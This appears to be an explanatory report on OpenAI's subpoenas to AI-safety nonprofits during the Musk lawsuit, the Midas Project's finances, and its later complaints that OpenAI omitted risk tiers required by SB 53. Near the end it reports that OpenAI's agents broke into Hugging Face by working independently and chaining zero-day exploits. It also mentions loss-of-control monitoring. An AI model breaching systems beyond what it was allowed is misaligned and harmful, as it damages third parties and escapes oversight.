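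In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman refused. OpenAI then countersued. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk* describes OpenAI's claim that it had recognized the bid as a feint but still had to divert resources to deal with it. The Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the counterclaims to proceed in August. The counterclaims covered the bid and various public statements by Musk, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025).

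Meta became involved in the case because of the bid. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* that, according to an OpenAI filing, Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about helping to finance it. OpenAI also said that Zuckerberg did not join the bid, according to NDTV.

The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask outsiders about Musk. If he was running a campaign to harm the company, secret payments to its critics could have been part of it. But the bid and Musk's public statements did not show that he had paid anyone. Critics also had their own reason to object, since many people in AI safety had long valued the nonprofit's control over the company.

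OpenAI dropped its original conversion plan in May 2025, but Musk filed an amended complaint and continued his lawsuit, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a list of dated summaries of the case. OpenAI still wanted a new structure and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block it. Several nonprofits were urging the attorneys general to intervene when OpenAI's subpoenas arrived.

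### Service in August, disclosure in October

OpenAI served Encode first. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates this to early August and describes two subpoenas, one to the organization and one to Nathan Calvin, its general counsel. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's home at dinnertime.

On August 19, a man knocked on the Oklahoma door of Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, with legal documents for him. Johnston was in California and heard about it from his roommate. Field (2025) reports in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the Midas Project and one for him personally.

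Some of this became public in September, when the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, described requests about Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin held back the rest because he did not want to distract from SB 53. On October 10, after California's governor had signed the bill, Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation in a thread on X. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported the accusation the same day. Other recipients then came forward, and by October 20 Field counted at least seven.

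| Recipient | What it does | Details of the subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Campaigns for AI legislation | Early August; one to the group, one to Calvin |
| The Midas Project | Monitors AI developers | August 19; one to the group, one to Johnston |
| Future of Life Institute | Grades AI companies and campaigns on AI risk | August to its president, Max Tegmark; October 2 to the institute |
| San Francisco Foundation | Makes grants as a community foundation | Questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and a request for everything on OpenAI's structure |
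| Ekō | Runs consumer campaigns against large companies | Included documents on OpenAI's governance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Does legal advocacy on dangerous technology | Included documents on two California bills |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Campaigned against OpenAI's conversion | OpenAI suspected a link to Musk |

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, looked for what the subpoena recipients had in common. He had worked with several of them to oppose the restructuring. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, but Page pointed out that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not. All four had joined public campaigns criticizing OpenAI's plans, and Page said all four had also publicly criticized Musk.

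OpenAI did not subpoena every critic. The Tech Oversight Project released The OpenAI Files with the Midas Project but had not reported a subpoena when Field wrote about the episode. Neither had Public Citizen, a large consumer group that opposed the conversion. OpenAI would presumably have subpoenaed both groups if it had planned to punish everyone who objected, but it might also have done so if it had been searching carefully for Musk's money.

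### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests the company had made to Encode. *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is strongly critical of the company, reprints them in full.

Five of the requests are mainly about contact with Musk or people around him. They cover any part he had in founding Encode, any coordination with him over its advocacy or an open letter to OpenAI, messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and any gift, grant or loan from him. Two of the five also cover Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, so Encode would have had to search for its correspondence with another nonprofit about OpenAI.

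Another request asked about the $97.4 billion bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI. The remaining three went further:

- documents showing every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

The demand to Johnston was similar but did not mention SB 53. It also covered for-profit companies' investments in OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to look for documents on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and on AB 501, which might have prevented OpenAI's conversion.

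The request about OpenAI's governance covered much of the Midas Project's recent work. The OpenAI Files drew on confidential conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, and the group's correspondence about its open letter included private information about people who signed. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI could have learned which of its former staff had talked to him. That could make future sources less willing to speak, and watchdogs need such sources to learn what happens inside a company.

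### How a third-party subpoena works

Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer for a party in a US federal civil case can sign and issue a subpoena in the court's name without a judge's approval. If the subpoena demands documents, the lawyer must notify the other parties before serving it. Any adult who is not a party can deliver it, including a deputy working a second job. Delivery by a deputy therefore did not mean that a court had examined the nine requests in Calvin's subpoena.

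The requests must still meet the general test for discovery, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restated in *Agrawal v. Musk* (2025), a different case involving Musk. The information must be relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Relevance is a fairly low bar, because a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself. To judge proportionality, courts consider factors such as the information's importance, each side's access to it and resources, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 45 also requires reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense on the recipient, and a court can penalize lawyers who ignore this duty.

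A recipient can object in writing to handing over documents within 14 days of service, or by the date for compliance if that comes first. For a subpoena served on August 19, the last possible day would be September 2. After a timely objection, the recipient does not have to produce the disputed documents unless a court orders it to. The two sides' lawyers often negotiate a narrower request at this point. If they can't agree, the party that wants the documents can file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order production.

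The recipient can also go to court first with a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do so if the subpoena would force disclosure of protected material or impose an undue burden. These disputes normally begin in the federal court for the area where the recipient must comply, though that court can sometimes transfer them to the court hearing the main case. Walter Isaacson, who wrote a biography of Musk, filed such a motion in March 2025 over a subpoena from another case in Northern California. The docket on PacerMonitor (2025), a service that tracks court filings, shows that he had to open a separate case. The filing fee was only $52, but his lawyer also prepared a declaration and exhibits, and legal work of this kind would be the main expense for a small nonprofit.

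OpenAI's subpoena to Meta went through most of these steps. OpenAI served Meta in June 2025, Meta objected in July, and OpenAI asked the judge to order production in August, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid* (Zeff, 2025). Meta replied that OpenAI should get the documents from Musk and xAI. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had their documents about the bid. OpenAI answered that its requests were narrow and necessary, partly because many of the conversations had been oral.

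Subpoena recipients usually pay their own lawyers. If a judge orders them to produce documents over an objection, the order must protect them from significant expense. *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013) also involved a subpoena to a nonprofit advocacy group. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that $20,000 was significant and that the party demanding the documents had to pay enough of the cost to make the rest insignificant. This protection depends on a court order and generally doesn't cover lawyers' fees for fighting the subpoena. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

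### The constitutional protection for private associations

Groups can also refuse to comply on First Amendment grounds, because the right to join with others to promote an idea would be worth less if opponents could easily find out who had joined.

The leading case is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organization, from the state, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its membership list. When the NAACP refused, the court fined it $100,000. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Members whose names had previously become public had lost jobs and faced threats, and Alabama had not shown a need for the list that justified this danger.

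In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors. The state collected thousands of names but rarely used them to investigate fraud. The court held that such a demand must be narrowly tailored to an important government interest, even if the state does not intend to publish the names.

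OpenAI is a private company, but the protection still applies in a private lawsuit because a court order forcing a group to disclose its associations is an act of government. The Ninth Circuit set out a two-step test for discovery in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage had sued to overturn it and wanted internal messages from the campaign that had persuaded voters to pass it.

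The group resisting disclosure must first show that disclosure would probably lead to harassment, loss of members or some other chilling effect. In *Perry*, people in the campaign met this requirement by swearing that disclosure would change how they communicated. The party seeking the information must then show that it is highly relevant, which is a stricter test than the ordinary one. That party must also show that it has tailored its request carefully and can't get the information another way. The campaign won, but the court limited this protection to private messages among the core group that planned its strategy.

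*Perry* binds federal courts in California but not those in Oklahoma, where Johnston lives. Courts there recognize the same kind of protection but weigh the interests involved in their own way. If OpenAI had tried to enforce Johnston's subpoena, it might have had to go first to a judge in Oklahoma.

### Applying the tests to OpenAI's demands

The requests for evidence of gifts from Musk are the easiest to defend. Evidence that he had secretly paid groups to attack OpenAI could support the company's claim that he was trying to harm it. Page, despite his criticism, accepted that OpenAI was entitled to seek relevant information about Musk's alleged harassment through well-founded, narrow requests. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how such funding would be relevant, especially when the links looked speculative.

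A court would probably take a view closer to Page's, because the standard for relevance is low and the judge had let the counterclaims proceed. OpenAI could have asked Musk for records of his gifts, but that request would not have helped much if he were hiding them. Asking each nonprofit a few questions about Musk's money would have been a reasonable check. Johnston told Field that he would not have minded being asked whether Musk funded his group. Calvin conceded that OpenAI might arguably have been acting in good faith if it had asked Encode only about its funders and any contact with Musk.

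OpenAI asked Encode for "documents sufficient to show" its funders, which takes less work than finding every document about them. But the request covered every funder, including people with no connection to Musk. Such a list is central to what the *NAACP* case protects, and OpenAI had already asked separately about gifts that Musk made "directly or indirectly". Its best argument is that a hidden gift might come through someone whose name the recipient wouldn't recognize, so only a full list would expose it. A court could have met that concern with less disclosure, for example by limiting the request to large gifts from 2024 onwards and allowing only OpenAI's outside lawyers to see the names.

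The request for everything about OpenAI's governance would be harder to justify because it was not limited to Musk, Meta or the bid. OpenAI already had its own governance records, but not its critics' discussions of them. Under *Perry*, strategy discussions inside Encode or the Midas Project would have strong protection. Messages to reporters or congressional offices might have less, because the recipients were outside the core group. A court could still find a request for all such messages too broad.

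OpenAI had a weak argument for asking about legislation. Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, and AB 501 might have achieved what his lawsuit sought, so evidence that he had organized support for either bill could have been relevant. But OpenAI asked for all documents on the bills, and discussions with a legislator about whistleblower protection have little to do with a takeover bid. The SB 53 demand was so broad that it would probably have failed the ordinary test for discovery, even before a judge considered the First Amendment.

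### Kwon's defence

Kwon published two statements on X in October, the first in reply to Calvin. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that OpenAI was defending itself. He said Encode was among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd for a safety organization to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

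He described the subpoena as "a routine step in litigation". It was not an accusation of wrongdoing and carried no penalty, and Encode could have said so if it had no relevant information. OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on the lawsuit and SB 53.

Kwon denied that the subpoena was about opposition to regulation. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it with other standards, but Field writes that OpenAI had publicly fought the bill. Kwon also pointed out that OpenAI was one of the first companies to sign the EU's AI code of practice, that it let US and British government institutes test its models, and that its staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation.

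OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual delivery company to serve the papers. Kwon said that deputies often do this work part-time and that the one who served Calvin had called him beforehand to arrange a time. The lawyers on both sides had been civil. Encode's counsel had said that some of the material did not exist and had refused to provide the rest.

In his second statement, about the other groups, he said several organizations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding and possible coordination. He also responded to the complaint that OpenAI had asked for "all" documents on SB 53, saying lawyers normally begin with such language and then narrow it through negotiation and objections. He thought critics were focusing on one word and ignoring hundreds of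 others that showed OpenAI's concerns.

Some of this is persuasive. Lawyers do start with broad requests, and Encode had chosen to file a brief in the case. Musk's side was also pursuing outsiders hard. His process servers and investigators tried 11 times to reach a former OpenAI executive before a judge let them serve her by Federal Express, according to Law360. Ray Seilie, a litigator, told NBC News that OpenAI could have forced Calvin to answer questions under oath for a full day. Because it asked only for documents, he thought it was sincerely looking for a connection to Musk, even if its suspicion was wrong.

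Other parts are weaker. Subpoena recipients avoid a penalty only if they respond properly, because a court can hold anyone who ignores a subpoena in contempt. Filing a brief about the public interest does not make a group a party to a lawsuit, and Page called it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing one. He added that Encode's brief included information about the group's funding. The Delaware attorney general had also filed a brief, which shows that people could take an interest in the case without working for Musk.

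Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. Kwon was roughly right that the group started around the time of Musk's first lawsuit, but that timing is poor evidence of a connection. The San Francisco Foundation and Ekō had both told OpenAI before their subpoenas arrived that Musk did not fund them. OpenAI did not have to believe them, but it could have asked only for proof that Musk was not a funder.

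OpenAI also suspected funders other than Musk. According to The Decoder, one of its lawyers, Ann O'Leary, spoke of funders with equity in OpenAI's competitors in general. This would explain why OpenAI asked for every donor, but it makes the requests harder to connect to a lawsuit about Musk. As Page noted, companies have no general legal right to know who funds their critics.

### Criticism inside and outside OpenAI

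Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas. "This doesn't seem great", he wrote, adding that he might be risking his career. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and did not discuss his views on SB 53, but he praised Calvin for speaking up.

Achiam agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public. He was more concerned that OpenAI would lose public trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". He drew this lesson from a 2024 scandal over agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Achiam considered the scandal OpenAI's most significant crisis, and was reassured when his colleagues admitted the mistake and corrected it. He thought dangerous uses of power grow out of many small, borderline choices that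 nobody challenges, and he meant his post to challenge the decision to issue the subpoenas.

He did not claim that the subpoenas were unlawful or that his employer meant to silence anyone. His objection would hold even if every request had been legally proper, so Kwon's point about routine litigation is a poor answer to it.

Grimmelmann was more concerned with the cost of responding. He told Field that the nonprofits would have to search their records extensively and write detailed answers, and that going to court to quash the subpoenas would be just as expensive. He expected the requests to have a chilling effect because they would give such a powerful company so much information. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees. Asked about Kwon's explanation, Grimmelmann said such an approach might suit a fight between giant companies, but called it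 "really oppressive" to use on nonprofits.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told NBC News that OpenAI was plainly trying to intimidate its critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered similar cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. This would fit both the overbroad requests and Seilie's view that the search was sincere, though the recipients would have had the same work to do whatever OpenAI's motive.

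Some of the harm came from public knowledge of the dispute. Johnston said insurers refused to cover the Midas Project afterwards. The subpoenas have also worried people who did not receive one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that they were among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders felt uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation. This is evidence that leaders are concerned, but not yet that anyone has dropped any work.

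### The August order on Musk's bid and Meta

A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, had at first let OpenAI investigate Musk's efforts to acquire the company. In August 2025 the judge reconsidered after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was, in the judge's words, "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on August 29 that the judge had, for the time being, blocked further discovery into the bid and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg.

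It is unclear whether the order applied to the nonprofits' subpoenas. It overlapped with the request to Encode about the bid and perhaps with the parts about Meta, so Encode would have had a good reason to refuse those for the time being. But the donor lists, SB 53 and OpenAI's governance were outside the subject Koenig describes. OpenAI also served the Future of Life Institute on October 2, more than a month after the order, so its lawyers evidently did not think the order barred every new demand to a nonprofit.

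Calvin cited the judge's criticism as evidence that OpenAI had behaved badly in discovery generally, which is fair. thezvi went further and treated it as a rebuke of OpenAI's requests to Encode. The judge's remark supports the nonprofits' complaint about the breadth of OpenAI's discovery, but it is not a ruling that the subpoenas they received were improper.

### What happened to the subpoenas and the lawsuit

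Encode's subpoena appears to have lapsed. Calvin said he had sent an objection explaining why Encode would not provide its private communications, and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." OpenAI therefore did not seem to be preparing to ask a judge for the documents. By contrast, it had gone to court for Meta's documents within about two months.

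Kwon and Calvin agree that Encode withheld material. Kwon described a process in which lawyers negotiate and narrow their demands, while Calvin said OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection. If Calvin is right, OpenAI never narrowed the SB 53 request. Its lawyers may have concluded from the August order that a motion would fail, or decided that Encode had nothing useful.

As of October 2025, Johnston had also avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. It is less clear how the other five subpoenas ended or whether OpenAI formally withdrew any of them.

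OpenAI has not publicly shown that Musk paid any of the seven groups for their campaigns against its restructuring. The one well-known financial link is the $10 million Musk gave the Future of Life Institute for safety research in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. That gift made it reasonable to ask the institute whether he had given more since, but it is weak evidence that he funded a campaign against OpenAI in 2025. It has no bearing on Ekō, which told NBC News that small online donations supplied more than 70 percent of its funding and that it had campaigned against Musk in 2025.

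OpenAI still says on its website that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign and that he coordinated with Zuckerberg. The page names none of the seven nonprofits. If OpenAI had found that Musk was paying them, it would have had strong reason to say so, although court rules on confidential evidence might have limited what it could reveal.

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. His bid for OpenAI came up again there after his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the lapse inadvertently opened the way for potentially damaging evidence about the bid.

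On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, according to Fortune (2026), and suggested that Musk would have a hard time overturning it. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. OpenAI says the court has since affirmed the verdict.

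Because Musk's claims were decided on the deadline, the jurors did not have to consider some of OpenAI's other arguments, including "unclean hands", the principle that a person who has acted wrongly in a matter may lose the right to a remedy. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict did not address whether Musk had any part in the nonprofits' campaigns.

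## The Midas Project and the cost of a legal demand

Tyler Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted from the Midas Project, but the subpoenas still did some damage. The organization had begun its programs with less than $25,000 about a year before the subpoenas arrived.

### A budget for one salary

Johnston came to AI from the animal welfare movement, where groups often press companies to change by threatening their reputations. In late 2024 he wrote on Manifund that almost nobody was using this tactic to address catastrophic risks from AI. He expected $50,000 to last the Midas Project a year, which came to a little over $4,000 a month, enough for his salary and minimal programs.

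The $31,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund covered about a fifth of what the group had requested in that round. Johnston did not know why the fund had paid only part, and he was seeking the remaining $119,000 on Manifund. His first priority was a co-founder or program director. He wrote that with as little as $30,000 more he could hire a second full-time employee, which he thought would help more than anything else because running the group alone was hard.

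When Johnston reported that some institutions were wary of adversarial work, OpenAI had not yet subpoenaed anyone over its restructuring. The subpoenas later gave cautious funders an example of what they had feared. Their caution also leaves watchdogs with less money for lawyers.

Funders also had ordinary reasons to hesitate, which Johnston listed himself. The first campaign had a weak record, and outside pressure might polarize staff at AI companies or turn them against safety work. He thought companies would take such campaigns seriously only once the campaigns reached a certain size. If the group still had no clear impact after a while, he would consider closing it or moving to related issues and strategies.

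### Early doubts about who was behind it

When Johnston introduced the group on an online forum for effective altruists, a reader complained that its website did not show who worked there, who funded it or what kind of organization it was. The reader wrote that, as far as a visitor could tell, one of the target company's competitors might be running it.

Johnston replied that he was the founder and had posted under his own name. He said campaign groups often don't publish staff lists, and that he wanted to protect contributors because the work could make powerful enemies. The law would in any case require the group to publicly disclose details of its funding in annual filings.

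That last point was weaker than it sounded, because Form 990s usually leave out donors' names and so would not have ruled out funding from a competitor.

OpenAI raised much the same question in its subpoenas a year later, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered it without one. A public list of large donors might have made the question unnecessary, but it would also have exposed them to the people Johnston was worried about. The group later adopted a rule against taking money from the companies it monitors, which addresses the forum reader's suspicion without naming any donors.

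### Sources who need to stay unknown

Most of the group's early monitoring, including the Seoul Tracker, used public documents. By late 2024 the group had also built a platform that tracked changes to AI companies' safety policies. Work of this kind doesn't require any source to take a risk. If Johnston had handed over every file behind the Seoul Tracker, OpenAI would have learned little that it couldn't read online.

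The OpenAI Files also depended on confidential conversations with former employees, who can describe what happened in meetings that left no public record. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, or may hope to work in the industry again.

Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". In an interview with A More Perfect Union, which Landymore reported, he said the demand also covered every potential investor the group had contacted and every text message and document related in any way to the restructuring. Together, the two subpoenas covered most of his correspondence about OpenAI.

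Johnston could object, and a court might well have protected his sources. But a former employee has to decide whether to talk to him before any court has ruled. Even if Johnston promises to keep the person's name secret, he can't guarantee that a court will let him. A careful source might therefore say nothing, and Johnston might never learn that the person had considered calling.

His group's main findings in 2026 relied mostly on publicly available material: safety frameworks, model documentation, website code and a public relations firm's list of clients. The group may have lost sources, or it may have been doing more of the work it had done with the Seoul Tracker, as a new state law had just made the published frameworks more useful to check.

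### What a $30,000 bill would have meant

Suppose the Midas Project had taken in $75,000 in the year before the subpoena, and a lawyer had charged $30,000 to review its messages, write objections and negotiate with OpenAI. The bill would have equaled 40 percent of the year's income, or a larger share if income was lower. At the group's rate of spending in late 2024, $30,000 would have paid for about seven months of work.

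Such a bill would also have equalled the sum Johnston had said would pay for a second employee. A large organization can cover a bill like that with small cuts in several places, but The Midas Project would have had to give up the hire or find another donor.

A free lawyer eliminates most of this expense, but Johnston would still have had to find the messages and explain who each person was and what the group had promised them.

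### The insurers' refusal

A few weeks after the subpoenas became public, Johnston said that insurance brokers were refusing to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of its part in the lawsuit. He suggested that intimidation was one strategy for constraining an organization's speech, "but making them uninsurable is another".

Liability insurance matters to a watchdog because the cost of defending a defamation suit can ruin it even if it wins. A suitable policy pays for the defence. Without one, the group has to decide whether each serious accusation it makes is worth risking everything it owns, and people may be less willing to join its board.

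Johnston tied the brokers' refusals to the news coverage, and the timing fits. But his statement is the only public account of them, and brokers might have been wary of a group that accuses rich companies of misconduct even without a subpoena. The refusals did not depend on whether OpenAI meant harm or whether its requests were lawful. They also outlasted the dispute, because an insurer can still find the news stories after discovery has closed.

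Publicity about the subpoena brought the Midas Project sympathy and prompted other groups to come forward, but Johnston says it also kept the group from getting insurance.

### Back to work on OpenAI

The Midas Project remained publicly active, and by September 2026 it had its own publication, Model Republic, and another senior staff member, Brittney Gallagher. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in the Romanian business outlet Capital, describes Gallagher as vice president and senior program manager. The publication and the larger senior staff suggest a sturdier organization than the one Johnston described in 2024, but they don't show how long its money would last.

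In February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI, which had subpoenaed it, of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. Publishing the accusation was legally risky for a group that had trouble getting insurance. Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly backed Johnston's group, writing that the wording OpenAI called ambiguous did not look ambiguous to him. Nolan reports that Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little and even lets a company change its safety plan as needed.

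In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Johnston told Fortune (2026) that a plain reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put the models involved at "critical", its highest level of cyber risk. He said the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating.

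By early September OpenAI had rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical for cyber risk. This made Johnston's reading look less alarmist, although it does not establish what rating the models in the July attack should have received.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made its broadest accusation against OpenAI on September 14, when it claimed that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This time the dispute was over a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet the law's requirement for a public safety framework.

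Under that framework, OpenAI is to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the system

It is then supposed to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each kind. The tier determines which safeguards the company has committed to use.

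OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. For each, it published a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. According to Forlini, none of the three cards gave a risk tier for any of the four categories.

OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its existing practices matched specific regulatory requirements.

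That reasonably explains why a company might keep two frameworks, but it doesn't explain the tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on risk tiers, with a heading for each of the four categories. OpenAI describes the framework on its website as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". If so, it is the document a regulator would be expected to check.

The Preparedness Framework is also an incomplete substitute because, according to the Midas Project, it has no assessment for loss of control. Capital notes that Astra's documentation does discuss whether people can control and direct the model, and describes a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. Readers can therefore see some of the safeguards, but without a tier they can't tell whether these are the ones OpenAI had promised for a model with that level of risk. Gallagher said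 the missing rating was especially worrying because it concerned loss of control.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, in which case the dispute is over whether it had to publish them. If it never assigned them, it skipped a step in its own framework. OpenAI did not say in its statement to Fortune whether it had assigned them.

The September complaint is stronger than the February one because anyone could check it by looking for the tiers in three system cards. In February, the two sides disagreed about how to read a sentence and about how independently a model could work, and only OpenAI could properly test the model's independence. A small group with no inside access is well placed to make a complaint like September's and would be unlikely to get it wrong.

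The possible fines are modest. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. That is 0.6 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for the law's main duties. Most of the pressure on OpenAI would come from an official finding that it had broken its safety commitments.

### How California responded

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can publish a complaint and send it to the state but can't sue OpenAI over it. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Around the beginning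 of October, the office subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face hack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

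OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

There is little basis for crediting the Midas Project with the lawsuit, because the attack alone gave the state ample reason to act. Some of the themes overlap, however. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. These are also allegations, and a public nuisance complaint does not establish that leaving out risk tiers broke SB 53.

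### A news site without reporters

With Model Republic, the group began investigating who pays for political messages about AI. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) examined similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He thought the similarities hinted at a coordinated campaign.

A larger investigation followed in April. Calvin had received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" of the news site The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the full title of the planned article and offered only a written exchange. Calvin sent it to Johnston, who found no public trace of such a reporter. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes how Johnston then ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 69 percent as fully written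 by AI, 28 percent as partly written by AI and three articles as written by humans.

Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also had the site's own code, which any visitor's browser downloads. The code included a button for generating a story draft and a field of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". A public database on the site recorded each article's automated editorial review. For the median article, a person took 44 seconds to resolve all the problems the software had flagged, and published it 10 seconds later. The software rated 42 of the articles as needing revision overall.

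This is strong evidence that the site produced articles with AI and very little human editing. Johnston's evidence about who ran it was weaker. He found only four posts on X that linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, who heads the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. Acutus had quoted Hynes as a source, and some of its articles suited his firm's clients. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) also connected the site with a PR firm.

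The connection to OpenAI takes several more steps. Novus listed Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* confirms that Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of Targeted Victory, helps run a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Johnston says Leading the Future has $125 million and that its main funders are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

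These connections may all be real even if money for Acutus did not pass through every one of them. Targeted Victory could have hired Novus for something else. Only about 15 percent of the site's articles (roughly 14) were about AI, while others favoured drug companies, the crypto industry and Republican Senate candidates. That mix looks more like a service for many clients than a project of one super PAC. A payment record or an internal message would make the case much stronger.

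Johnston hedged in parts of the article, writing that OpenAI's super PAC "may be" using Acutus if he was right. His headline went further and said the PAC appeared to be funding the site. Futurism called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and had received no reply from the company when it published. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, later wrote that Johnston had "caught" Build American AI, an advocacy group affiliated with Leading the Future, paying the contractor. Sympathetic writers who repeat a cautious finding can make it sound more certain in this way, and a watchdog without insurance has good reason to correct them.

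One reader of the article thought the site was made by someone unprincipled and ignorant about journalism, and didn't deserve so much investigative effort. The reader also wanted the author to explain who he was and where his funding came from, since Model Republic's about page listed no author. Johnston's name was on the article, but the group was still being asked this question almost two years after the first complaint.

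### The anonymous accounts

Johnston disclosed in April that he was not a neutral observer of this political network. He wrote that it had targeted him through an anonymous account on X, using AI-generated posts to make it look as if ordinary people opposed OpenAI's critics.

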